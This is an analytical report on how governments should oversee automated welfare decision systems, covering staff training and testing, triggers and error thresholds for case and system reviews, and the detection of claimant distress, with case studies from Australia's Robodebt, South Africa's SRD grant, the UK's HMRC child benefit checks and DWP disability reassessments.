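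Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as issued in 2019, based training requirements on a system's impact level. It required no training at the lowest of four levels, documentation for staff on how the system worked at the second, and both documentation and a course at the third. The highest level added recurring courses and a means of verifying that staff had completed them. In the US, memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks.

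An agency could easily meet these duties without ensuring that its staff understand the system. Canada's highest level verified that staff attended training, which is little evidence that they can spot a false debt. The American requirement to assess operators comes closer to testing that ability, but an agency could satisfy it with a multiple-choice quiz.

### Does training improve judgement?

Some experimental evidence supports giving staff practice with a system's failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had met rare failures of the program during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything they should have. The sample was tiny and the task was very different from social security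 work, so the result is a reason to try the method and measure its effect locally, but the figures are not reliable enough to plan around.

The evidence for explanations is weaker than their place in official guidance suggests. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Seeing how a simple model worked helped participants predict its output but made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An agency that shows staff the factors and weights behind every decision may get the same effect.

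Showing people how confident the program is in each case seems to help them decide when to trust it, but does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people's trust better matched the program's reliability, but joint decisions did not improve. They suggested that people also need information the program lacks. In a benefits office, that might come from a payslip or a conversation with the claimant. An officer can learn from the printed figure of 15 in 100 to be careful with flags in general, but she still has to find out whether this flag is one of the 15.

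None of these experiments tested benefits officials who had a queue of cases and an upset caller on the line. Training staff on real failures is plausibly useful but little tested, so an agency that relies on it should run its own tests.

### Testing staff, and the agency

To test reviewers, the agency slips files with known errors into their ordinary queue and counts how many they catch. The errors should resemble those the system makes, such as averaged income, an employer entered twice under different names or a two-year-old address. The agency must also include correct files, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks. It must block any letter or payment change that a test file would trigger.

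A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 seeded errors scores 70 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, so a test this small is too imprecise for ranking individuals. Pooled results from a team can show which errors people miss, and if nearly everyone misses the same one, the screen is probably at fault.

**Explaining a decision to the person affected.** An officer explains a real, anonymised decision to a volunteer who has claimed benefits. The agency then asks the volunteer which fact settled the decision, where that fact came from, what evidence would change the result and how to challenge it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects agencies to be able to explain decisions to individuals and to courts. To explain a robodebt in plain words, an officer would have had to tell someone, "We assumed you earned this in weeks when you told us you weren't working,"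 which might have troubled some of the people who approved the letters.

In a refusal exercise, a supervisor tells an officer to process a case that should not go ahead, for example because the claimant has mentioned suicide or the only evidence of a debt is an average. The officer has to decline, say why and get the action stopped. The agency times the stop from the officer's first objection until no letter, deduction or debt collector can reach the person.

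Responsible officers, executives and lawyers should take a version of this exercise too. A lawyer might be asked to leave an unfavourable opinion in draft, or an executive might be given a launch date that falls before the pilot's results. If a junior officer correctly objects and nothing is halted, the agency has failed the exercise even though the officer passed.

### When training shifts the blame

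Training makes an officer easier to blame for errors, which can protect the managers who set her targets. An agency can point to a completed course and say that she should have caught the error, even if she had to clear 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, about 11 minutes each, or had no way to change the result.

The NSW Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) shows how this can happen unintentionally. It holds executives ultimately accountable for safe use, but it also invites agencies to write AI responsibilities into individual performance plans. Everyone is both "accountable" and "responsible" for reporting a system they believe may lead to unethical, illegal or unsafe decisions. Managers are "consulted" about such reports and executives are "informed", but nobody is assigned to answer them. An officer who doesn't report such a system has therefore failed in a duty,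 but a manager who reads a report and does nothing may not have.

The same guidance makes managers accountable for providing enough training but lists nobody for them to consult about it. Frontline staff know which cases confuse them, so leaving staff out wastes that knowledge.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on training alone. Staff still need training, because without it they also get blamed, and claimants have even less protection. A fair rule would let an agency hold an officer responsible for missing an error only if she had the information to see it, the time to look and the authority to act. The agency can check all three from its own records before it starts a disciplinary case.

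Officers need a way to report faults they cannot fix themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must develop clear pathways for staff and others to report safety concerns about AI. Its guidance on those pathways sets no deadline for a reply and does not mention reprisals. Both omissions matter because DHS staff did raise concerns about Robodebt, and some felt silenced and left the department.

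A protected reporting channel should bypass the managers who run the project, and copies of serious reports should go to a body outside the agency. Whoever receives a report should have to reply in writing within a fixed time and either act or give reasons for not acting. The agency should accept anonymous reports, although they are harder to investigate, and should treat retaliation as misconduct.

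Even a well-designed reporting channel could become another way to blame junior staff if managers later ask why an officer never used it. To prevent this, the rules should state that an officer who reports a risk in good faith has met her duty, and that whoever receives the report is accountable for what happens next.

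## What should trigger a review?

Staff warnings protect people only if someone has to act on them. Review triggers create that duty, but they work only if an official must start the review without first debating whether one is needed.

Case reviews and system reviews need separate triggers because correcting one decision can leave the fault in place. This happened when DHS corrected only the robodebts that tribunals had set aside. An agency can also spend a year investigating its software while the claimant who exposed the fault still can't pay her rent. Some events, such as a death, should trigger both kinds of review.

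### When to look again at one person's case

| Event | What the reviewer must find out |
|---|---|
| The person asks, by any route and in any words | What they think is wrong |
| An adverse decision would have severe effects, such as ending someone's only income | Whether the evidence supports it, before it takes effect |
| Records conflict, or a fact is missing | Which record is right, or where to get the fact |
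| Something suggests that the person is vulnerable | Whether they could understand the agency's letter and answer it |
| The person's circumstances have changed | Whether the decision rests on facts that are no longer true |
| The person has not replied | Whether the letter reached them |

Agencies already accept that a request should lead to a review. The Digital Transformation Agency says that people affected by an AI system should be able to raise concerns about the decisions it assists. But a request is the least reliable trigger for vulnerable people, and the other five events make the agency responsible for starting the review.

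The more severely a decision could harm someone, the earlier it should be reviewed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants decisions that could cause serious harm to have a plan for correcting errors and more scrutiny than those whose effects are brief and easy to reverse. An agency that is about to end someone's only income should therefore review the decision before the money stops. Something as simple as a hospital address or a remark on the telephone can indicate vulnerability, although distress itself is harder to measure.

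A failure to reply should trigger a review, but it is the trigger that agencies are most tempted to use against people. Someone may not reply because they have moved, are in hospital, cannot read the letter or are too frightened to open it. Under Robodebt, a missing reply led straight to income averaging. It is safer to try a second channel, check whether the letter came back or anyone opened the online message, and look for a recent change of address.

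Some people will still be impossible to reach. The agency can't pay them forever, since some will have died or emigrated. It can reasonably suspend payment eventually, provided that a person makes the decision and records each attempt at contact, and that payment restarts with arrears as soon as an entitled claimant gets in touch.

### When a bank deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a harder case, because a claimant who replies promptly may still have no way to explain the fact that matters. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults without enough money to support themselves. It now pays R370 a month.

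The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs two automated checks on each applicant. It searches for the person in government databases, such as those of the tax office and the unemployment insurance fund, and it asks banks how much money went into the person's account that month. If the total exceeds R624, SASSA refuses the grant.

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA told her the bank check had found additional income. According to Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026), she testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards burying her mother. She was one of 79 people whose testimony supported a court challenge to the grant's rules.

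A bank record shows the amount of a deposit but often not its purpose. Lawyers writing in the Daily Maverick list other payments that look like income, including short-term loans, payouts from savings clubs, transfers within a household and money held for someone without an account. A claimant could briefly explain any of these if asked.

Under regulations of April 2022, the bank result prevailed if it conflicted with the databases, so a conflict settled the case without anyone having to ask about it, when it should have prompted a review. Applicants could appeal online but could not submit evidence that they had not provided with the application, so Sibya would have had to explain the burial money before SASSA told her that it mattered.

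In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the two organisations that had brought the challenge, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) held that "income" meant money received regularly from work, business or investments. He declared the rules authorising the bank and database checks invalid, allowed new evidence on appeal and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's records. SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports.

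The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and argued that a wider one would catch mistaken refusals. Twala thought the delay would still harm applicants. A review after the refusal is probably too late for someone who needs the money for food this month, which is a good reason to ask about an unexplained deposit before refusing.

The National Treasury also defended the bank check, calling it the most reliable evidence of people's means. It estimated that ignoring loans and gifts could increase spending on the grant by up to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but he found that officials were using these safeguards to exclude eligible people and save money.

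The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that Herman van Eeden, for the social development department, told the judges that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month. He warned that payments would stop if the court changed the checking method. Jason Brickhill, for the organisations, said the databases might wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants. He said people lodged a million appeals a month and 99 per cent failed, which "ought to be a massive red flag".

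The 33 per cent figure is uncertain. Twala's judgment records a similar estimate, a 35 per cent false rejection rate, which researchers inferred in 2021 from the age of the unemployment data and how quickly people change jobs. Re-examining a random sample of refusals would provide stronger evidence, and the estimate is ample reason to do so.

The appeal court reserved its judgment, and allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that it had still not ruled when officials briefed Parliament later in the year. Meanwhile, the appeal suspends the High Court's orders, and SASSA's contracts with six banks for these checks run until July 2027.

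Van Eeden was right that officials cannot examine everything by hand. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would occupy about 1,100 full-time staff. But the software could ask the applicant what a large deposit was for, and refer the case to a person only if the answer conflicted with other records. Some applicants would describe wages as gifts. Several months of bank records would expose many of them, because wages, unlike funeral contributions, tend to recur, though casual earnings would be harder to identify. That many appeals also point to a fault in the rules, and changing how SASSA treats one-off deposits would settle more cases than hiring more reviewers.

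### When to look again at the whole system

| Event | What the agency must check |
|---|---|
| Parliament changes the law, or a court or lawyer doubts the agency's reading of it | Whether each rule in the software is still lawful |
| The data, the software or the population changes | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| Error rates differ between groups | What the system gets wrong about the group with more errors |
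| Similar complaints arrive together | Whether they have one cause |
| The agency loses an appeal | Who else received a decision on the same reasoning |
| Staff report a fault | Whether it appears in a random sample |
| Someone suffers serious harm | Whether the system contributed, even if staff followed the procedure |
| A scheduled date arrives | Whether the system still works, and whether the other triggers do |

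A change in the law should top the list of review triggers because software won't reflect the new law until someone updates it. Australian officials continued to cancel some people's payments after the law on cancellation had changed. Scheduled reviews also matter because they can catch faults that have caused no visible event.

Losing almost half of all applicants within a month should trigger a review to find out who they were, whatever the cause. In South Africa, applications for the grant fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, when the new regulations took effect, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in successful applicants to the updated digital process. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350,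 so some of the fall was deliberate.

A review of individual decisions would miss eligible people who don't apply, because they never receive a decision. The organisations in the SRD grant case say that about 14 per cent of eligible people lack the internet access they need to apply (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). An agency therefore needs to compare the number of applicants with an outside estimate of how many people qualify.

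Section 6.6 of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance covers part of this list. The agency asks for a monitoring plan with set intervals and measurable criteria, and gives five examples of events that "could influence" the plan: system upgrades, error reports, changes in input data, deviations in performance and feedback from stakeholders. It also warns of data drift, in which incoming data no longer resemble the data used to train the model, and concept drift, in which the relationship between the data and the thing predicted has changed. Concept drift would occur, for example, if irregular earnings became common among people who had committed no fraud.

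These events may change how an agency monitors its system, but section 6.6 does not require a system review after any of them, and it sets no numerical thresholds. Elsewhere, the guidance tells agencies to revise their assessment when data sources, functions or user groups change, which is closer to a review trigger. The firmest requirements in section 6.6 are about incidents. Agencies must have a process for dealing with them, and a governance body or senior executive must oversee the repair.

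The Ombudsman's 2025 guide is more useful once something has gone wrong. Its checklist requires agencies to have a way to find out how many errors the system made and how much harm they did, and to correct them promptly without waiting for complaints. It also calls for ongoing monitoring and review to keep decisions legal, accurate, fair and consistent. An agency could combine the two documents by adding changes in the law and lost appeals to the Digital Transformation Agency's trigger events, and making each event start the search for other affected people that the Ombudsman's checklist requires.

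### Setting a number for wrong decisions

Some triggers need a threshold. Suppose an agency expects 3 per cent of its decisions to be wrong, and reviewers re-examine 400 random decisions each month. They should find about 12 wrong ones, but chance alone can make the count 9 in one month and 15 in another. The threshold has to be high enough that such variation doesn't trigger a review, but low enough that a real increase in the error rate does.

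The standard deviation measures how far the monthly result usually strays from the expected one. For a random sample it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points

In quality control, it is common to investigate any result more than three standard deviations above the expected rate. Here the expected rate is 3 per cent and the standard deviation is 0.85 percentage points, so the limit is 3 + (3 × 0.85) = 5.55 per cent, or 22.2 cases out of 400. A system review is therefore triggered by 23 or more wrong decisions in a month.

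| True wrong-decision rate | Wrong decisions expected in the sample | Chance of finding 23 or more in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 28% |
| 6% | 24 | 61% |
| 8% | 32 | 96% |

The rule raises a false alarm only about once in 30 years if the true rate stays at 3 per cent, but it is slow to detect moderate deterioration. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the agency would wait an average of 3.6 months for the alarm. By then, an agency that decides 20,000 cases a month would have made about 1,450 more wrong decisions than it expected.

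If the agency also starts a review after two consecutive months with 19 or more wrong decisions, the average wait falls to about 2.7 months, and false alarms still occur only about once in 23 years. Where errors are dangerous, the agency could set a lower limit or audit more cases, though either would create extra work.

This calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers reach the right answer. If they check only whether the software followed its instructions, they will approve every debt calculated by averaging. Reviewers have to start from the law and the evidence, and sometimes call the claimant.

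The overall rate can also be low even when the system works badly for one group. Suppose that people with irregular earnings make up 5 per cent of cases and receive wrong decisions 15 per cent of the time, while everyone else's rate is 3 per cent. The overall rate is only 3.6 per cent. A typical sample would contain 20 people from this group and three wrong decisions about them, too few to prove anything. The agency should audit perhaps 200 extra cases from such a group each month and leave them out of the overall rate.

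### A steady error rate can still be unacceptable

Quality-control limits detect a change from the expected error rate, however high that rate is. If an agency's system had always decided 10 per cent of cases wrongly, the same formula would put the limit at 14.5 per cent, or 58 of the 400. Reviewers could find 40 wrong decisions every month for years without triggering a review. Robodebt's central error was similarly constant, because averaging was part of the design from the start.

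The agency therefore needs a separate ceiling on the error rate, based on how much harm a wrong decision does. A rate of 3 per cent might be tolerable for parking permits. It would be hard to defend for decisions about care at home, where an agency making 20,000 decisions a month would get 600 wrong. No rate is acceptable for errors caused by an unlawful rule, and one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a system review.

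If an audit finds 12 wrong decisions in 400, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, so the agency cannot conclude that the system stays below a ceiling of 3 per cent. The agency should have to show that the whole plausible range is below the ceiling, which gives it a reason to audit more cases.

Raising the expected rate should require a system review and a written reason from the responsible officer. If the agency simply recalculates the expected rate from the previous year's results, the actual rate can rise from 3 per cent to 4 and then to 5 while each month looks normal by the latest standard.

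### Why appeals hide errors

Many agencies would rather count successful appeals, which cost nothing extra to collect. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong, and 2 per cent of the people who received a wrong decision appeal and win. The agency could report that only 200 of its decisions, or 0.2 per cent, were overturned. Its true error rate is 10 per cent, which is 50 times higher, and 9,800 wrong decisions still stand.

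The number of reversals depends on how many people are able to appeal as well as on how often the system errs. An agency with only 2,000 wrong decisions would also record 200 reversals if 10 per cent of the people wronged appealed and won. If the first agency shortened its deadline for appeals, so that only 1 per cent of the wronged claimants won, its reversals would halve and its record would seem to improve.

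The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of accuracy. If half succeed, the system might be poor, or claimants might be appealing only when they have a strong case. A very low success rate might mean that the decisions are sound or that appeals repeat the original mistakes. South Africa's tribunal checked applicants against the same kinds of records that had led SASSA to refuse them, so the failure of 99 per cent of appeals is very weak evidence that the refusals were right.

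The causes of appeals are worth examining because one successful appeal can reveal a faulty rule that affects thousands of people. This is why the list of triggers includes a single successful appeal.

### The UK's child benefit checks

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. In 2025 it began a large programme that used Home Office travel records to find families who might have left the country. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which has opened an inquiry into the programme, says HMRC hoped to save about £350 million over five years.

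HMRC had tested the idea between March and December 2024, suspending payments to 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries. Before opening an enquiry, it checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, judged in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that the pilot had shown the data to be effective, because 61 per cent of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50 per cent for HMRC's other child benefit checks.

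Those results were a reasonable basis for choosing whom to question, but not for stopping payments before questioning them. Even with the payroll check, 39 per cent of enquiries had not found an ineligible claim. Before the full launch, HMRC could have calculated that about 46 per cent of the original matches were wrong, assuming that everyone the check removed and everyone in that 39 per cent was entitled.

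Instead it dropped the payroll check, opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, and immediately suspended payments without telling the families first. Some had never travelled: The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and others who had booked business trips but changed their plans. Removing a safeguard that the pilot had relied on should trigger a system review before launch.

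HMRC then struggled to say how many families it had wronged. By the end of October it had confirmed that more than 3,600, about 15 per cent, were eligible (BBC, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). The figure for the end of November was 14,994, or 63 per cent, according to a parliamentary answer cited in *HMRC warning* (Laleye, 2025). In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that it was 17,048, almost 72 per cent (Sledge, 2026, *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*).

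The first figure was low because HMRC compared the families it had already cleared with everyone it had suspended, including thousands whose cases were still open. Any trigger based on that percentage would have started a review too late. HMRC would have learned more by choosing 100 suspended families at random in the first week and resolving each case.

In March 2026, after further checks, HMRC lowered its count of wrong suspensions to about 13,700 and put the number of ineligible families at 9,600. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives an even lower figure of over 8,000 "genuine, eligible claimants" whose payments HMRC had suspended without warning. These totals may not count quite the same people, so each needs its date and definition. Even the lowest is more than twice the number of people suspended in the whole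 pilot.

Part of the uncertainty comes from families who did not reply. In January HMRC still had 5,600 open cases in which nobody had answered its letters or calls, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). It deemed those families to have left the country. Many probably had, but a family that had moved across town might look the same as one that had moved to Spain. If all 5,600 were later counted among the 9,600 ineligible families, people who had not replied made up more than half of HMRC's successes.

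The early signals did, to a fair extent, lead to a review. The National Audit Office found that HMRC improved its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. This was far quicker than anything DHS did about Robodebt. HMRC brought back the payroll check and stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry based only on travel and payroll data. It now gives people at least a month to prove their entitlement and another month before it considers ending the payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

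The response still came after the suspensions, because HMRC had launched on a scale that left little time to learn. A first batch of a few hundred enquiries, with payments continuing, would have exposed the problem with far less harm. HMRC would still have kept most of the £60 million that the National Audit Office says the first rollout saved, losing only a few weeks of payments to families who had really left the country. The National Audit Office told HMRC to be clear in future about how much risk it will accept and to monitor what claimants experience, which amounts to setting a threshold and measuring against it.

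### How many triggers are too many?

Each trigger takes staff time, and too many can make reviews worse, because reviewers who can't clear their queue will start approving files unread. Delay itself harms new applicants who have no income while they wait, so the agency should keep paying existing claimants during a review and give urgent applicants provisional support.

The staff time spent on reviews is easier to judge per error found. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions a month, 300 of them are wrong, and each case review takes half an hour.

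| | Review every decision | Review only decisions that meet a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 33 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions found | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 0 | 120 |
| Hours for each error found | 17 | 4 |

The triggers in this example catch 60 per cent of the errors with 15 per cent of the work of reviewing every decision. Whether that is good enough depends on how seriously the missed errors harm the 120 people affected. If reviewers cost £30 an hour, reviewing every decision costs about £500 for each wrong one found. That is worth paying to keep someone from becoming homeless, but not to prevent a delay to a £10 payment. An agency should therefore review every decision to end someone's only income or essential care, and use narrower triggers for the rest.

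System reviews take longer, so a broad set of triggers is practical only if the first step is small. Someone outside the project could spend a few days checking whether an alarm has a harmless explanation, and open a full review if it doesn't. If an agency tracked 20 independent measures with three-standard-deviation limits, chance alone would cause a false alarm about every 20 months, which is rare enough to justify tracking them all. A death or an adverse legal opinion should lead straight to a full review.

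Some triggers will lead to reviews that find no problems. This may be because the decisions are sound, or because the reviewers have stopped looking carefully. Before retiring such a trigger, the agency should audit a random sample of the cases it selected and of the cases it didn't.

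## What counts as significant distress, and how can an agency detect it?

Distress can be harder to detect than a lost appeal or a change in the law, which leaves a document that can trigger a review. The only sign of distress may be an unanswered letter, and two officials who notice it may disagree about how serious the distress is. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which facts count as signs of significant distress and where to look for them.

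### Four grades of distress

The grades below are a proposal. They depend mostly on facts that a frontline officer can ask about or find on file.

| Grade | Example | Markers |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | A man has to send the same payslip twice | Lost time, but no effect on food, housing or health |
| Ordinary upset | A woman is furious that the agency has correctly refused her an allowance | Tears, anger or a complaint from someone who can still pay for essentials and knows what to do next |
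| Significant distress | A man with depression stops opening his post after his payments stop | No money for food, rent or medicine within the next week; an eviction notice; inability to answer letters or keep appointments; a recent emergency admission or contact with a crisis service |
| Immediate danger | A caller says she sees no reason to stay alive | Any statement about suicide or self-harm; no food or essential medicine today |

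One marker is enough to place someone in a grade. Tone of voice is a poor guide, because someone who hasn't eaten for two days may sound calm and polite, while a person may shout without being in any danger. Any mention of self-harm belongs in the top grade until a trained person has spoken to the caller, so frontline staff don't have to guess whether the caller means it.

Inability to engage is the sign of distress that agencies most easily mistake for a lack of interest. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been moving people from Employment and Support Allowance, an older benefit for people too ill to work, to Universal Credit. It closed 1,640 of their claims because they had not "engaged" as required, according to figures that Disability News Service obtained and the Polish-language news site Polish Express repeated in *Tysiące niepełnosprawnych osób straciło świadczenia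 z powodu błędów*. Of these claimants, 900 qualified for extra help that DWP offers to people it considers especially at risk, and 1,080 had asked for adjustments to the process. Some may have found work or chosen not to claim, but for more than half of them, DWP had grounds to suspect another explanation before it closed the claim.

### When the decision is correct

Distress does not show that a decision is wrong. Someone whose income is over the limit is not entitled to the payment, however distressed they are. But a correct decision can still leave them without food within days, and the agency controls when the payment stops, how it tells the person and how quickly they must repay any debt.

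The process can also do harm, even when the decision is favourable. DWP's *Advanced Customer Support*, a summary of the department's reviews of serious cases in 2023–24, describes a claimant who had trauma flashbacks while filling in a disability assessment form.

The right response is to leave the decision in place and change how the agency carries it out. An officer can explain the refusal by telephone, spread repayments over a longer period, check for other benefits and put the person in touch with a food bank or a crisis service. None of this requires payments that the law doesn't allow. Some people will exaggerate to get easier terms, but giving a longer repayment plan to someone who didn't need one costs little. The officer should also ask for a case review, as they would for any other sign of vulnerability.

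### What the official scales measure

The *Risk consequence guidance table* from Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency grades distress, like other harm, mostly by how widespread it is. Under harm to people, distress first appears at "major", as part of significant public harm. Under access to services, "public distress" is major and "significant public distress" is severe. Only the privacy row mentions the distress of "some individuals", which it rates as moderate.

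The table has no numbers, so an assessor cannot tell how many people must be affected for distress to be "widespread", or how long someone must go without money before the harm is "profound". Its easiest threshold to check concerns the government's reputation. One sign of a severe consequence is that a minister expresses a loss of confidence in the agency. The table gives no comparable sign of severe distress, such as an eviction or a hospital admission.

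In its 2022 framework, the New South Wales Government instead gave "psychological harms" one row and graded them mainly by whether they could be reversed, from "reversible with negligible consequences" to "significant or irreversible". This at least lets one person's suffering reach the top of the scale. But the next grade down, "reversible with significant consequences", also uses the word "significant", and the glossary doesn't help assessors decide what that means because it defines significant harm as harm that "leads to significant concerns". Its example is a child-protection rule under which a child is at risk of significant harm when worrying circumstances are present "to a significant extent".

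Reversibility is also hard to judge for psychological harm. A panic attack passes within the hour, while a depression that follows an eviction may lift after two years or keep returning for life. Under the framework, a harm is reversible if "some level of effort, cost and time" can undo it, and that definition could cover both the panic attack and the depression.

CSIRO explains that the replacement framework treats uses that could cause irreversible harm as high risk by default. This should send more benefit systems to expert review. However, the framework still rates a planned system, so staff need markers like those in the first table to recognise a person in distress after launch.

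### Disability reassessments and suicide

The best-known evidence that benefit decisions can cause serious distress across a population comes from England. From 2010, the UK government used a standard checklist, the Work Capability Assessment, to reassess people already receiving out-of-work disability benefits. *Only Making Things Worse*, a study of people with mental illness who wrongly lost disability benefits, reports that 1.5 million people were due for reassessment and links the policy to a plan to cut £18 billion from welfare spending. People carried out the assessments, but independent reviews found the process "impersonal and mechanistic", a criticism also made of automated systems.

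*'First, do no harm'* (Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2015) compared 149 English local authorities between 2004 and 2013 to test whether suicides and other signs of poor mental health rose faster where more of the working-age population had gone through reassessment. The study compared each area with its own past, so permanent differences between rich and poor areas could not explain the result. It also adjusted for unemployment, wages, local economic output, council spending and earlier trends.

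| Outcome | Additional number per 10,000 people reassessed | 95% confidence interval | Estimated total in England, 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 6 | 2 to 9 | 590 |
| People reporting mental health problems | 2,700 | 548 to 4,840 | 279,000 |
| Antidepressant items prescribed | 7,020 | 3,930 to 10,100 | 725,000 |

The 590 suicides were about 5 per cent of all suicides in England over the period. Some of the study's checks make coincidence less likely. Barr and colleagues found no similar association with suicides among people over 65, whom the government did not reassess, or with heart conditions, which reassessment should not affect quickly. More reassessments in one period also predicted worse mental health in the next, but not the reverse.

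The main limitation is that the suicide figures are for areas, so they cannot show whether the people who died had been reassessed. Some might have been waiting for an assessment, been related to someone who had lost money, or had no connection with the policy. Other changes in the same places at the same time could also have contributed. The policy progressed faster in deprived areas, and the researchers' adjustment for this may be incomplete. The results are good evidence that the policy did harm, but they cannot establish why any particular person died, and they are not a sound basis for estimating deaths under another scheme from the number of people in it.

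The study also counted everyone who received a result, including those who kept their benefits, so it cannot separate the effect of losing money from the effect of being assessed. Stress may begin before any decision. Barr and colleagues cite Norwegian research in which new applicants' mental health symptoms increased before their disability benefits began.

Newer research mostly addresses a different question. *The relationship between work disability and subsequent suicide or self-harm* (2022), a review, describes four studies that followed people over time and found more suicide or self-harm among disability pensioners than among people without a pension. This is unsurprising, since people receive these pensions because they are ill. Comparing people with the same diagnosis is more informative. One study found lower suicide mortality among people with schizophrenia who had a disability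 pension than among those without one, and another found no association among people with multiple sclerosis. The pension may have protected the people with schizophrenia, or those who managed to obtain it may already have had more support.

These studies help show who is at risk, but not what happens when an agency refuses or cancels a pension. A stronger test would link individual benefit, health and death records and compare people who scored just above and just below the threshold for support. The two groups should have had similar health on average when they were assessed, so a later difference would be much easier to attribute to the decision.

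### Where to look, and whom each route misses

Most ways of finding distress depend on someone speaking up.

| Route | What it can show | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre records and messages | Mentions of self-harm, hunger or eviction, often on the same day | People who never get through, or hide how bad things are |
| Complaints | Faults that people can describe | People too ill, frightened or ashamed to complain |
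| Advocates | The same problem in several clients' cases | People without an adviser, especially where services are full |
| Welfare calls | Needs that nobody has mentioned | People without a working telephone, or who don't answer unknown numbers |
| Surveys | How common milder distress is | People in crisis, who are less likely to reply |
| Coroners' reports | Failures that contributed to a death | Survivors, and deaths that nobody connected with a benefit |
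| Internal reviews | What the agency did before a death or serious harm | Cases that staff never hear about or refer |

Routine statistics are of limited use for detecting significant distress. DWP publishes the number of complaints it receives, closes and upholds, with categories of reasons. A complaint about a late payment is counted in the same category whether the claimant had to borrow £20 or lost her flat. Call-centre staff could record the markers in the first table in seconds, using a few tick boxes.

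Advocates can notice faults that look like isolated mistakes to agency staff. The Australian Council of Social Service's *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an automated system that wrongly recorded a living person as dead, which affected their payments, and another person who received nine automated letters in one day. The council wants the government to fund advocacy groups to help design such systems. An agency could also give advocates a direct contact who must act on urgent reports.

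An agency can also look for signs of distress in health assessments. DWP told MPs, in evidence that UK Parliament published in 2026, that it has started tracking every safeguarding referral from these assessments. DWP's *Clinical Governance Annual Report 2025 to 2026* counts safeguarding reports by category of abuse, but someone who can't afford food may fit none of those categories. DWP's *SCP minutes 29 April 2025* (2025) show that the department's Serious Case Panel was still discussing the need for a clear definition of safeguarding.

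### What DWP learns from deaths

DWP investigates some deaths and serious harms through Internal Process Reviews. Under the 2023–24 rules, a case qualified if someone had died, suffered serious harm or apparently attempted suicide, and there was a suggestion that DWP's actions or omissions had contributed. A case also qualified if an outside body had involved DWP in a formal review or an inquest, even if nobody alleged that DWP was at fault. Only staff can refer a case, but families, councils and MPs can bring one to their attention.

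DWP completed 87 of these reviews in 2023–24 and identified lessons in 68 of them. Outside bodies were also examining 15 of the 87 cases. The reviews check whether staff followed the department's procedures, so a case can pass even if the procedure itself is dangerous. Australia's handling of the Robodebt deaths had the same weakness.

The number of reviews is a poor guide to the number of deaths. DWP completed 40 in 2020–21, fewer than half the later figure. *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns* (Dunton, 2025) reports that DWP's annual report for 2024–25 mentions 59 reviews launched, which is a different count from reviews completed. In a written answer to MPs in November 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP minister Stephen Timms said that referrals and acceptances had risen in 2025–26. He attributed this to staff knowing more about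 the reviews and to more outside inquiries, some of which qualify automatically. He also warned against using the figures to infer why people had died. A rising count may therefore mean that DWP is finding more of the harm that was already occurring.

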